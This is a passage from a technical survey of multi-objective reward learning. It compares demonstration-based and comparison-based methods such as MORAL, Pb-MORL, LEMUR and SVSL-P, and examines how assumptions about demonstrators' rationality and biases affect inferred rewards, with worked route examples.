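The attack failed because both learned rewards discourage breaking vases and MORAL does not allow negative weights. The annotator could shift the balance between helping and cleaning, but no balance between them rewards breakage. This protection depends on the experts' agreement. If one expert had been careless with vases, the annotator could have raised that expert's weight. The ban on negative weights would also prevent a well-meaning annotator from correcting a bad habit that both experts shared.

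#### Who sets the weights

MORAL takes demonstrations from several people, but one annotator decides how to balance them. If the courier answers the questions, the robot will mostly deliver packages, and the helper's demonstrations will affect only how it behaves when it stops for someone. Peschl acknowledges this and mentions voting as an alternative, but did not test voting. MORAL also needs a separate AIRL run for each expert, which Peschl and colleagues consider impractical for large collections of real demonstrations. They suggest grouping similar behaviour automatically instead.

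### Later extensions and a less favourable test

Later methods change different parts of the pipeline. With the Pareto IRL method of Kim and colleagues, a user chooses among trained policies with different trade-offs instead of answering questions during training. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reverses MORAL's second stage. Each comparison uses known weights, such as "which is better if speed counts for 70%?", and the system learns the reward vector from the answers. This method needs no demonstrations, but the annotator must judge trajectories under weights that may differ from their own.

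In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of MORAL by other researchers. They rebuilt it as a baseline for their own method, which learns a separate reward from each person's comparisons and keeps updating those rewards during training. The tasks involved a lunar lander, a hopping robot, a running robot and a robot arm that closes a drawer. Each task had two simulated teachers with different priorities, such as speed and low energy use. MORAL received 50 demonstration episodes and up to 5,000 comparisons. They also replaced PPO with a more sample-efficient algorithm, which improved MORAL's results.

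MORAL still trailed LEMUR in all four environments. On the lander and the hopping robot, it improved only at first. Its true returns on the hopping robot peaked midway through training and then fell steadily. Adikari and colleagues attribute the decline to the fixed AIRL rewards, which become unreliable once the policy reaches situations absent from the reward networks' training data. Peschl and colleagues had noticed a milder form of the problem when a new policy trained on a finished AIRL reward performed worse.

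On the running robot, the distribution over weights also collapsed. Adikari and colleagues attribute this to MORAL's method of estimating weights, since changing the training algorithm does not affect it. The distribution normally narrows somewhat after thousands of answers, but Peschl's experiment with oversized rewards also gives reason to expect a collapse.

The size of LEMUR's advantage is harder to judge. LEMUR trains six policies, and each teacher's score comes from whichever suits that teacher best, so the two scores may come from different policies, while MORAL's single policy must satisfy both teachers. The rebuilt version of MORAL also learned rewards that depend only on the robot's state. Energy use depends on the robot's actions, so those rewards could represent the energy-saving teacher's preferences only indirectly. Neither point explains why MORAL's returns on the hopping robot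 fell after their peak, and that decline is stronger evidence against keeping the learned rewards fixed.

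## Can comparisons replace the demonstrations?

In the test by Adikari and colleagues, MORAL's fixed rewards seemed to become unreliable once the policy went beyond what the demonstrations covered. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) see a more basic problem with demonstrations. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, they call it risky to learn objectives from recorded behaviour, because the resulting rewards may only separate the best behaviour from the rest and score the rest inaccurately.

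Suppose the courier always takes route A (6 packages, nobody helped), and a neural network has to learn the courier's reward from recordings of those trips. Any reward that ranks A first fits the recordings, whether it ranks B (4 packages, 3 people helped) above or below C (1 package, 5 people helped). This does no harm while route A is open. If roadworks close it, the robot has to choose between B and C, and the recordings don't show which is better. A single comparison of B with C would have settled their order.

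The objection matters most for pipelines like MORAL, which search for a compromise that may be nobody's first choice. It is weaker when demonstrators sometimes make mistakes, because those mistakes show how they rank the other options.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection but replaces only half of what demonstrations do. It learns a reward for each objective from comparisons and then each person's weights from demonstrations, which reverses MORAL's order. In its example, a driver who cares twice as much about time as about fuel can cross the city (time cost 1.8, fuel cost 2.0) or take the highway (2.1 and 1.2). The driver takes the highway because its weighted cost is 5.4, compared with 5.6 for the city. An observer who knows the four costs can conclude from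 this one trip that the driver's weight on time is below 73%, without taking up the driver's time as a comparison would.

### What demonstrations supply

Demonstrations can convey norms that nobody thinks to ask about, such as avoiding the vases in MORAL's delivery world. If the robot instead learns two rewards from comparisons, one for packages and one for people, no weighting of them can penalise a broken vase. If an annotator rejects a trajectory because of a vase, the system can only treat the rejection as a mistake. A more flexible reward network could learn about vases from overall comparisons, but only if some clips contain a broken vase and the annotator notices it.

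Demonstrations also guide the agent towards good behaviour, as they did in the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues. Instead of demonstrations, LEMUR, the method of Adikari and colleagues, has the agent spend 50,000 to 100,000 steps seeking out unfamiliar states before anyone answers a question. On the simulated running robot, skipping this phase made early learning faster but final results worse. This exploration probably works less well for a delivery robot, which could visit many unfamiliar street corners without ever delivering a package.

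Finally, demonstrations reduce the number of questions, as Palan and colleagues found with DemPref.

### Three ways to ask

Three recent methods learn a reward vector without demonstrations. They differ mainly in the questions posed about a pair of trajectories. For the delivery robot, the questions would be as follows.

| Method | Question to the annotator | What the system must know beforehand |
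|---|---|---|
| Pb-MORL | Which is better if packages count for 70% and people for 30%? | The number of objectives and the weights behind each answer |
| LEMUR | Which is better by your own priorities, or by weights close to them? | Who gave each answer and, in the main version, that person's weights |
| SVSL-P | Which delivers more? Which helps more? Which do you prefer overall? | The name of every objective |

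### Comparisons under given weights

*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* introduces Pb-MORL, in which a neural network outputs one reward per objective. The Bradley-Terry model combines these rewards using the weights stated in the comparison question.

When the weights are known, either-or answers are enough to recover the separate rewards. Suppose an annotator prefers route B to route A when packages count for 55%, but A to B when they count for 65%. Let p be A's advantage in packages and q be B's advantage in people helped. The first answer means 0.55p < 0.45q, and the second means 0.65p > 0.35q, so p is between 0.54q and 0.82q. The true ratio of p to q is 2 to 3, or about 0.67, and questions with weights closer to 60% would narrow the range.

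In each round of feedback, the system picks 300 pairs of short clips and collects a preference for each pair under each of 10 weight vectors. It updates the reward network and recalculates the rewards of all stored experience. It then trains a single policy that takes the weights as an input, so a user can change priorities later without retraining.

The paper proves that if an annotator can consistently compare any two trajectories under any weights, the answers are enough to find the best policy for every set of weights. Comparisons that put all the weight on one objective also show whether one policy dominates another, so they could identify a route like D (2 packages, 4 people helped), which is Pareto-optimal but not the best under any weights. However, the working algorithm maximises a weighted sum, so it would not choose D.

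In the experiments, a program answered every question by calculating the weighted true reward. The baseline was an agent trained directly on the true rewards. On three small benchmark tasks, Pb-MORL performed about as well as the baseline on average over random weights, though on one task with rare rewards it covered a smaller range of trade-offs. On a simulated energy store and a simulated highway, Pb-MORL achieved a higher average than the baseline. The paper attributes this to the flexibility of preferences, but the program computed its answers from the true rewards, so they cannot contain information those rewards lack. A likelier explanation is that the learned reward was easier to train on, or that the baseline was poorly tuned. On the highway, the baseline's performance dropped sharply during training and recovered slowly.

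People would find these questions much harder than the program did, because a weight has no meaning until the units are set. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that the result of a weighted sum depends on how each objective is measured. If the driver's time were measured in units a tenth as large, the two values would be 18 and 21, and the same two-to-one weights would favour the city. An annotator told that "packages count for 70%" has to guess how many packages equal one person helped, which is the trade-off the system is supposed to learn from people.

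### One reward for each annotator

Like MORAL's, LEMUR's reward vector has one component per person, but each component comes from that person's comparisons. Each person can then choose among the six policies that LEMUR trains.

The main version also uses known weights, as Pb-MORL does. Each person's reward network has an output for every objective, and each question comes with weights drawn at random near that person's own. For someone who puts 60% of their weight on speed, the weight on speed is between 51% and 69% in about two thirds of the questions. This variation helps the network separate the objectives, but this version requires a list of objectives and an estimate of each person's weights.

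Adikari and colleagues also tested a version that uses neither. Each annotator answers according to their own priorities, and a small group of networks learns a single score for that person. On the running robot, this version still found good compromises, though its results were somewhat worse and varied more between runs. This design is more realistic, but it combines each person's trade-offs into one number, so there is no weight to adjust if the courier later decides that helping people matters more.

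For the running robot, each simulated annotator answered 3,900 questions by default, but 260 were enough for adequate policies. With 300 questions, 50-step clips eventually gave better results than 35-step clips or single steps. Choosing the most informative pairs to compare helped only slightly.

Adikari and colleagues also tested Pb-MORL, giving it the same number of answers as LEMUR. On the hopping robot, LEMUR's policies covered a clearly wider range of trade-offs than Pb-MORL's, with a hypervolume of 3.67 million against 2.27 million. On the other three tasks, the differences were within the variation between runs.

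LEMUR's annotators never see what the trained policies do, because every question uses clips from the initial exploration phase. Adikari and colleagues attribute LEMUR's advantage over MORAL to rewards that keep updating during training. But those updates come from new answers about the exploration clips, so the wide coverage of the exploration phase may contribute as much to the advantage.

One test, on the running robot, used answers from people. The researchers played two annotators, one who wanted speed and one who wanted calm, low-effort movement. Each answered 200 questions in under 30 minutes. Training on only the first annotator's answers produced long, bounding strides, while training on only the second's produced a low crouch. LEMUR produced a gait in between. This shows that the method can work with human answers, but the annotators knew the system and were told to disagree in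 a simple way.

### Grouping people with similar weights

SVSL-P, the method of Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, asks about each objective separately and then asks for an overall preference. The separate questions tie each reward to a named objective. The overall answers show how people weigh the objectives, and the algorithm uses them to sort people into groups. It repeats two steps:

1. Assign each person to the group whose weights best reproduce their overall answers.
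2. Adjust the rewards and each group's weights to fit the answers better, giving priority to the answers about single objectives.

It merges groups whose weights are nearly the same. Meanwhile, it trains a policy that takes weights as input, as in Pb-MORL, and continues to collect comparisons of trajectories generated during that training.

The tests used 15 simulated people in a firefighting task and 28 in a driving task. The table shows how many unseen overall comparisons each method predicted correctly, and the hypervolume of the policies for its final groups. The first row shows results for a version of the method that learns only from a fixed set of comparisons made before training.

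| Method | Firefighting: correct | Firefighting: hypervolume | Driving: correct | Driving: hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed comparisons | 91.5% | 0 | 77.1% | 0.48 |
| Pb-MORL | 92.2% | 31.4 | 89.0% | 1.19 |
| SVSL-P | 96.8% | 38.8 | 90.8% | 1.18 |
| Trained on true rewards | – | 40.5 | – | 1.23 |

In the firefighting task (first row), a reward that predicted 91.5% of comparisons correctly still produced useless policies. Comparisons therefore do not always stop a reward from misjudging unfamiliar behaviour. SVSL-P did much better with questions about what the agent was doing during training.

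SVSL-P also benefited from data that resembles demonstrations. 80% of the trajectories used for its first comparisons came from policies already trained to pursue the simulated people's priorities. The system did not treat these trajectories as examples to copy, but a real project would still need a source of such good behaviour. The fixed version had the same trajectories, so they were not enough by themselves.

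The main obstacle is the number of answers people must give. With the published settings for the firefighting task, SVSL-P runs 400 rounds of questions, in which 11 people each judge 300 pairs in three ways. That is about 4 million answers, or 264,000 per person. At nine seconds each, one person would need 660 hours. SVSL-P's questions are easier for people than Pb-MORL's, but there are more of them. Pb-MORL received about 1.5 million answers in the same test. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that real applications will require fewer answers.

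#### A test with real travellers

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) applied an earlier version of the grouping method, for single decisions instead of trajectories, to real choices by 388 Swiss train travellers. Each traveller had chosen between two routes nine times. One set of weights for everybody matched 80.7% of the choices, and three groups matched 84.5%. The largest group cared about comfort, the second mostly about time and the smallest about cost. Business travellers were more than twice as common in the second group as in the whole sample, and shoppers were nearly twice as common in the smallest. The algorithm was not given the purpose of the trips, so this is good evidence that the groups reflect real differences.

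The travellers, however, gave only their overall choices. The researchers generated the answers about single objectives from the timetable, counting a route as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains. In 28% of the pairs, those two criteria did not agree, so the algorithm could rank either route as more comfortable. When it had to use the same weights for everyone, it put 99% of the weight on comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that it used this freedom to fit "comfort" to people's overall choices. Naming an objective is therefore not enough, because a loosely defined objective can end up including preferences unrelated to its name.

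### When each kind of data is worth its cost

Comparisons alone make most sense when people can recognise each objective in a short clip but cannot easily measure or demonstrate it. A delivery robot can count packages, so nobody needs to compare clips for that objective. Politeness is a better candidate because people can recognise it but the robot has no direct way to measure it. The agent also needs a cheap and safe way to explore, such as a simulator, because much of the behaviour annotators judge will be bad.

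Demonstrations are worth using when nobody can list all the norms that matter, when the agent is unlikely to find good behaviour by itself, or when recordings already exist. Learning whole rewards from demonstrations, as MORAL does, takes far more of them than just getting an agent's training started.

A promising compromise is to rank a few demonstrations above the agent's own attempts, as LEOPARD does. If a demonstrator avoids vases and the agent breaks them, this ranking can teach the agent to avoid them even if the annotator never thinks about vases. Comparisons among the agent's own attempts then rank the second-best options, which demonstrations don't do. But LEOPARD's mixed results are a reason for caution. None of the experiments with Pb-MORL, LEMUR or SVSL-P measured whether a system learns more when a person demonstrates for an hour than when they answer questions for an hour.

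## What must be assumed about the demonstrator?

A demonstration shows what somebody did. To infer a reward from it, a method also needs a rule that connects what people want with what they do, which the designer has to supply. Most inverse reinforcement learning uses one of three such behavioural models: optimality, Boltzmann rationality or maximum causal entropy. Most methods also assume that the demonstrator has a fixed goal and settled habits, pursues every objective equally well, and has preferences that a weighted sum of the objectives can express.

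### Three models of choice

Under optimality, the demonstrator always takes the best action. This gives sharp conclusions, since a single trip along route B (4 packages, 3 people helped) puts the weight on packages between 0.4 and 0.6. But the model breaks at the first mistake. A Boltzmann demonstrator with equal weights and β = 1 takes route B with probability

$$\frac{e^{3.5}}{e^{3}+e^{3.5}+e^{3}}=\frac{33.1}{73.3}\approx 0.45$$

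and takes routes A (6 packages, nobody helped) and C (1 package, 5 people helped) 27% of the time each. A is optimal only for weights of at least 0.6, and C only for weights of at most 0.4. Ten trips include both A and C with probability 92%, and then no weight makes all ten trips optimal.

Under Boltzmann rationality, those mistakes are evidence about the reward. If the demonstrator takes A and C equally often, the two routes must score the same, so 6w = 5 − 4w and w is exactly 0.5. A flawless demonstrator could not reveal w this precisely. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove that in some simple decisions a Boltzmann chooser's behaviour reveals the reward completely, while a perfect chooser's reveals nothing about it.

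The model also lets a system estimate its uncertainty. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) simulated Boltzmann demonstrators with β = 2 in 100 small grid worlds. Its method's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 52% for an earlier method that used a cruder approximation. However, those demonstrators followed the assumed rule exactly. Under that rule, a mistake is less likely the more reward it loses, and mistakes otherwise follow no pattern. If someone underestimates the traffic on route A every morning, more recordings make the system more confident in a wrong answer.

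Maximum causal entropy describes a demonstrator who values randomness for its own sake and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big]$$

where H is the entropy of the choice of action and α sets how much it counts. It is mathematically convenient, because fitting it amounts to matching the expert's average features. It differs from Boltzmann rationality in how the demonstrator sees the future. A Boltzmann demonstrator chooses noisily now but values each action as if every later choice will be perfect. A causal-entropy demonstrator counts later randomness as a benefit, and so likes to keep options open.

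Suppose a left turn leads to a street worth 3.3, and a right turn leads to a second junction with three exits worth 3 each. A Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 turns left 57% of the time. For a causal-entropy demonstrator with α = 1, the three equal exits add log 3, or about 1.1, so the demonstrator values the right turn at 4.1 and takes it 69% of the time. A system that interprets the second demonstrator's choices with the Boltzmann model will infer that turning right is worth 0.8 more than turning left, when it is worth 0.3 less.

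### Which mistakes each model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out how far a demonstrator can depart from each model before an algorithm with unlimited data learns a wrong reward. They used two standards for a correct reward. The looser one requires the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

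| Assumed model | Right best policies if | Right ranking of all policies if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | The demonstrator is optimal and shows every optimal action | Never guaranteed |
| Boltzmann rationality | The best actions are the most frequent in every state | The demonstrator is a Boltzmann chooser, with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | The demonstrator maximises causal entropy, with any α |

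By the looser standard, assuming Boltzmann rationality works for almost any pattern of mistakes, provided the demonstrator still chooses the best action more often than any other. But a pipeline like MORAL needs the stricter standard, because its compromises depend on how the experts rank their second-best options. By that standard, the assumption is robust only to a wrong β.

A wrong β does no harm in this analysis as long as the learned reward is free to change size, because the error only makes the reward larger or smaller. The courier from the earlier examples, with a weight of 0.8 on packages and β = 1, takes A, B and C on 71%, 26% and 4% of trips. If the weights must sum to 1, a system that assumes β = 5 estimates the weight on packages at 0.63, and one that assumes β = 0.2 estimates it at 1. Under the first estimate the courier looks almost indifferent between A and B, and under the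 second the courier seems not to care about people at all.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found that underestimating β is safer than overestimating it, and that fitting β to data from real people helps even when their errors are systematic. The route example shows one reason overestimating is the more dangerous error when data is scarce. A single stray trip along A multiplies the odds of a weight of 0.7 over one of 0.5 by about 149 if the system assumes β = 10, but by only 1.2 if it assumes β = 0.2. With β = 0.2, the system learns almost nothing from the stray trip, but it can still recover over the next few trips.

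### When no weights fit

Suppose a demonstrator takes route D (2 packages, 4 people helped) on every trip. For every weight on packages, route B or route C scores higher than D, so no weight explains the choice.

A Boltzmann fit always produces an answer, so getting one doesn't rule out the problem. If the weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, the best fit to a demonstrator who always takes D has a weight of 0 on packages and a β of about 0.4, which would mean that the demonstrator cares only about people and is rather careless. Even this fit gives D a probability of only 30%. A robot trained on the resulting reward takes route C and delivers half as many packages as the demonstrator.

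If the demonstrator could have randomised, tossing a coin between B and C would have done better on average than D. Choosing D would then be a mistake for someone who cares about averages, and the weighted sum correctly treats it as one. Once random policies are available, every Pareto-optimal average is optimal for some set of weights. But a shop that needs at least 2 packages on every trip would reject the coin toss, because C brings only 1. Whether weights are enough therefore depends on whether people judge the robot by its averages or by each trip.

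A single reward can't express some goals even when they depend only on averages. In another 2023 paper, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards...*, Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward, which depends only on the current step, can express a multi-objective goal only if that goal amounts to a weighted sum. Suppose a city wants to raise whichever average is lower, packages or people. Route A scores 0 by this rule and route C scores 1, while a coin toss between them averages 3.5 packages and 2.5 people and so scores 2.5. But under any reward function, whether a pair of weights or a neural network, the expected return of the coin toss lies halfway between the returns of the two routes, so it can't be higher than both.

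The best policy for that city takes B on 80% of trips and C on 20%, which averages 3.4 of each. At a weight of 0.4, B and C tie for the highest weighted sum, so B alone, C alone and every mixture of the two are equally good by that measure. If the city's own driver demonstrated the 80–20 mixture, a method that fits weights could recover the 0.4 without capturing why the driver mixed B and C.

### Can a system learn the biases too?

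Every behavioural model is a guess, so it would help if a system could learn the model from the same recordings as the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, argue that this is impossible without further assumptions. They divide a person into a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour, including any biases. Here are four ways to explain someone who takes route B every day.

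| What the person wants | How the person chooses | Best route for this person |
|---|---|---|
| Packages and help, equally | Picks the best route | B |
| To avoid both, equally | Picks the worst route | A or C |
| Nothing | Takes B out of habit | Any |
| Packages only | Wrongly believes A is closed | A |

All four predict the same trips, so recording more trips cannot distinguish them. Asking the demonstrator questions has the same problem, because answering is also behaviour. Someone who always picks the worst route might also pick the worse option in a comparison.

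A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. The argument has three steps:

1. Any reward and planner that explain the behaviour also generate it: run the planner on the reward. So the shortest description of the behaviour alone is at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation of it.
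2. A few extra instructions turn a description of the behaviour into an absurd explanation. One version is a person who wants nothing and simply behaves this way. Another is a person who wants exactly these actions and performs them perfectly. A third wants to avoid exactly these actions and always fails.
3. The absurd explanations are therefore about as short as the shortest explanation of any kind, including the true one.

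"About as short" allows a difference of a few instructions, so the true account could in principle still be the shortest. Nothing guarantees this, and there is some reason to expect the opposite, since a realistic account of a person's goals and biases contains detail that the absurd accounts leave out. However, the result only rules out relying on simplicity alone, and it doesn't apply to a designer who is willing to assume something about the planner.

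*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019) is the best-known attempt to assume less. Rohin Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce a demonstrator's planner across many related tasks. This required either a set of tasks whose rewards were already known or a starting assumption that the demonstrator is close to optimal. In the route example, a researcher could create a task with a known reward by spending a week paying the person for each package. If the person now takes A, then habit, a taste for the worst route and the belief that A is closed all become poor explanations, though the researcher still has to assume that the person wants the money.

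This answers Armstrong and Mindermann only in part. It still requires an assumption beyond the observed behaviour, but shows that the assumption can be modest. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, cite the work as finding that biases are difficult to learn without prior knowledge. Chan and colleagues describe its benefit over a plain Boltzmann model as very limited, which Shah's team attributed to the neural network being more brittle than exact planning.

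### How much does a wrong model matter?

Reward learning must assume something about the demonstrator, and that assumption will be at least slightly wrong. This is tolerable if a small error in the demonstrator model causes only a small error in the learned reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that this is not guaranteed in general. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies identically.

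One of Skalse and Abate's theorems concerns the discount factor γ, which sets how much less a demonstrator values later rewards. Psychologists' estimates of γ vary widely. If the assumed γ differs even slightly from the true one, the learned reward can be at a distance of 0.5 from the true reward, which they describe as nearly orthogonal. In their 2023 paper, they had expected a nearly correct γ to give a nearly correct ranking.

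Large rewards and penalties that cancel out can produce this effect. Suppose the demonstrator has γ = 0.9 and is indifferent to visiting a certain depot, but the system assumes γ = 0.91. One reward function that fits the data gives 910 points for entering the depot and subtracts 1,000 points for leaving one step later. At γ = 0.91, the visit is worth 910 − 910 = 0 points, which matches the demonstrator's indifference. At the demonstrator's actual γ of 0.9, it is worth 910 − 900 = 10 points, more than any delivery route. The reward and penalty can be arbitrarily large, so even a tiny error in γ can outweigh everything else. An analogous theorem holds for errors about how the environment responds to actions.

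Another theorem concerns small errors in the observed behaviour itself, such as those from recording too few trips. Demonstrators who barely respond to reward can have opposite priorities and still act almost alike. With β = 0.01, someone with a weight of 0.8 on packages takes route A on 33.8% of trips, and someone with a weight of 0.2 takes it on 32.8%, so an error of one percentage point is enough to mistake one for the other. For the courier with β = 1, who takes A on 71% of trips, the same error would hardly matter.

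#### The case for optimism

Hong and colleagues also begin with a worst case. For any set of recorded actions on a continuous scale, they construct a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but leads the system to infer a reward with more than half the maximum possible error. The construction is contrived because it changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the exact actions recorded, and not at almost identical ones.

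To rule out such cases, they assume strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter has begun to make an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. If both the model and the real demonstrator satisfy this condition with a constant c, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde{\mathbf w}-\mathbf w^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

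where $\mathbf w^*$ and $\pi^*$ are the true weights and behaviour, and $\tilde{\mathbf w}$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the inferred weights and assumed behaviour. The squared error in the weights can grow no faster than the error in the model.

For a Boltzmann choice among routes A, B and C with β = 1, c is about 3.1. If the model predicts B on 45% of trips and the demonstrator takes it on 52%, the divergence is about 0.01, and the bound limits the typical error in the weight to 0.08. With β = 10, c is almost zero and the bound is useless, because a nearly perfect demonstrator behaves the same way over wide ranges of weights.

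In experiments, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the model of the demonstrator improved. Hong and colleagues simulated people who are short-sighted or who overestimate their control over chance, and then recorded 10 people playing a lunar landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers blended more of the players' real behaviour into the model, its estimate of the landing pad's position steadily improved.

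Skalse and Abate object that this analysis assumes the data identify a single reward, which is rarely true. They also object that it measures distance between parameters, even though a small difference in parameters can reverse the ranking of policies and a large one can leave it unchanged. Finally, they find the log-concavity condition hard to interpret.

The two sets of results probably describe different situations. Hong's experiments each had a single unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, so the reward could not include a hidden bonus at a depot. A system that only has to weigh packages against people is similar. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward stays in the set. The theorems are more worrying for MORAL's other stage, in which AIRL fits a neural network that could represent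 many strange rewards.

#### Getting the type of bias right

Chan and colleagues tested what a designer gains by modelling a bias. They simulated biased people by changing one part at a time of the equation that an ideal planner solves, for instance by shortening the planner's horizon or making good outcomes seem more likely than they are. They compared a system that was given the bias with one that assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10.

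The Boltzmann assumption often gave worse results than ignoring the recordings and keeping the prior. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. A system that assumes they considered both infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

Even without an exact model of the demonstrator, the system in many cases did much better than under the Boltzmann assumption if it knew the type of bias but not its strength. It also gave better estimates than under that assumption when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a hard limit on planning.

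A demonstrator's bias can even make the reward easier to infer, if the system models the bias well. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their priorities, and their recordings reduced the system's uncertainty by only 0.004 out of 1.386. Drivers who planned three steps ahead overtook recklessly if they cared a lot about speed and merged if they didn't, and their recordings removed about half of the uncertainty. But the system has to know the bias precisely to benefit, and each simulated driver had only one bias, whereas real people have several at once that nobody has fully catalogued.

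### Neglected objectives

A single β assumes that people pursue all their objectives with equal care. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own coefficient:

$$P(\tau)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, w_i\, f_i(\tau)\Big)$$

where $f_i(\tau)$ is the total of feature i along the trajectory. The formula also shows why the problem is hard. Only the product of $\beta_i$ and $w_i$ affects behaviour, so a demonstrator who doesn't care about people ($w_i = 0$) and one who cares but is too busy to notice them ($\beta_i = 0$) produce the same trips. This is a small, everyday version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

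Merker and colleagues respond by having the robot ask for new demonstrations. It uses variance and a language model to sort features, much as in *Asking Smarter Questions*. To judge whether a feature varies too much, it compares the feature's variance with the variance in simulations where a planner either controlled or ignored that feature. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that take it into account. When it refits the reward, it gives the neglected feature a low β in the old demonstrations and a high β in the new ones.

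Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm that carried a mug past a laptop and a person. Demonstrations after the robot named the neglected feature raised the true quality of the learned behaviour by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the worst and best trajectories. Extra demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018. Quality still fell by 0.016 when the robot first showed people what it had learned so that they could spot the fault themselves.

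The gain is small, and the test was easy in one respect, because the robot always named the right feature. The more striking result is that additional unguided demonstrations made the reward worse, even though people knew all four objectives and had just been reminded of them. Collecting more data of the same kind may therefore not correct for a neglected objective.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

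Most methods assume that all of a person's demonstrations come from the same policy. But someone new to a delivery round explores for a while first, so their policy changes as they learn. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can still infer when the demonstrator's goal stays fixed but their skill improves.

The answer depends on how the demonstrator improves. If we know only that the demonstrator has no regret in the long run, meaning that their average shortfall from the best fixed choice shrinks to zero, an observer can learn the best action by assuming that the latest action is the best one. The observer's total loss is then at most 1 more than the demonstrator's, if rewards lie between 0 and 1. But no rule can recover the rest of the reward. For example, a demonstrator who always takes route A has no regret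 whether A is far better than the other routes or all the routes are equally good.

The observer can learn more if the demonstrator's estimates of the rewards converge to the truth and their choices follow the Boltzmann formula. The observer counts how often the demonstrator has taken each action and estimates the rewards by taking logarithms of the frequencies. If the demonstrator learns fast enough, the average error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations.

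The guarantee is weaker for actions that the demonstrator rarely takes. Suppose the courier picks routes at random on the first 20 trips and then follows the usual pattern for 180 more. From all 200 trips, the observer would estimate that A is worth 0.92 more than B, close to the true 1.0, but that B is worth only 1.4 more than C, when the true difference is 2.0. The random period distorts the estimated value of C, the worst option, most because it accounts for slightly more than half of the trips along C.

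Hong and colleagues tested a similar case in their landing game, using partly trained programs as demonstrators. The error in the reward again grew no faster than the gap between the demonstrators and the assumed expert. Neither paper covers people whose goals change while they learn, such as a courier who starts to care about the people on the route after meeting them.

### Several demonstrators, none of them optimal

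It is also possible to do without a model of the mistakes and assume only a limit on their cost. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask the designer to declare, for each demonstrator k, the largest amount $\epsilon_k$ by which that person may fall short of the best policy. Every reward that respects all of the limits stays in the feasible set:

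$$\mathcal{R}=\Big\{r:\;\max_{\pi}J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_k)\le\epsilon_k\ \text{ for every } k\Big\}$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy π under reward r, and $\pi_k$ is demonstrator k's policy. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set.

Suppose one person always takes route A, another always takes route C, and the designer declares that neither person's score is more than 0.6 below the best route's. Route B is the best route when w is between 0.4 and 0.6, with a score of 3 + w. A scores 3 − 5w less than B, so w must be at least 0.48. C scores 5w − 2 less than B, so w must be at most 0.52. B is the best route for every remaining weight, although nobody demonstrated it.

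Kim and colleagues prove that the feasible set approaches the right one if either some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour or the demonstrators' mistakes are varied enough to rule out every seriously wrong reward. In their grid world, 20 hidden portals offered shortcuts, and each demonstrator knew only one of them. Kim and colleagues scored each learned reward by how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy under that reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With maximum-entropy fitting, it only dropped from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method assigns high reward to whatever the demonstrators did most often, and most of them ignored most of the portals.

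They also fine-tuned a small language model on arithmetic tasks with five tools, where each demonstrator could use only one tool correctly. With all five demonstrators, the learned model preferred the correct answer 75% of the time over one with at most one error. Maximum-entropy fitting averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

The method replaces a model of human error with numerical limits that someone has to choose. In the route example, no weight satisfies limits below 0.5, while limits of 2 allow any weight from 0.3 to 0.7. If the real limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. The constraints also never exclude a reward that is the same everywhere, so to pick a useful reward from the set, the method must also assume a baseline policy that is clearly worse than the demonstrators.

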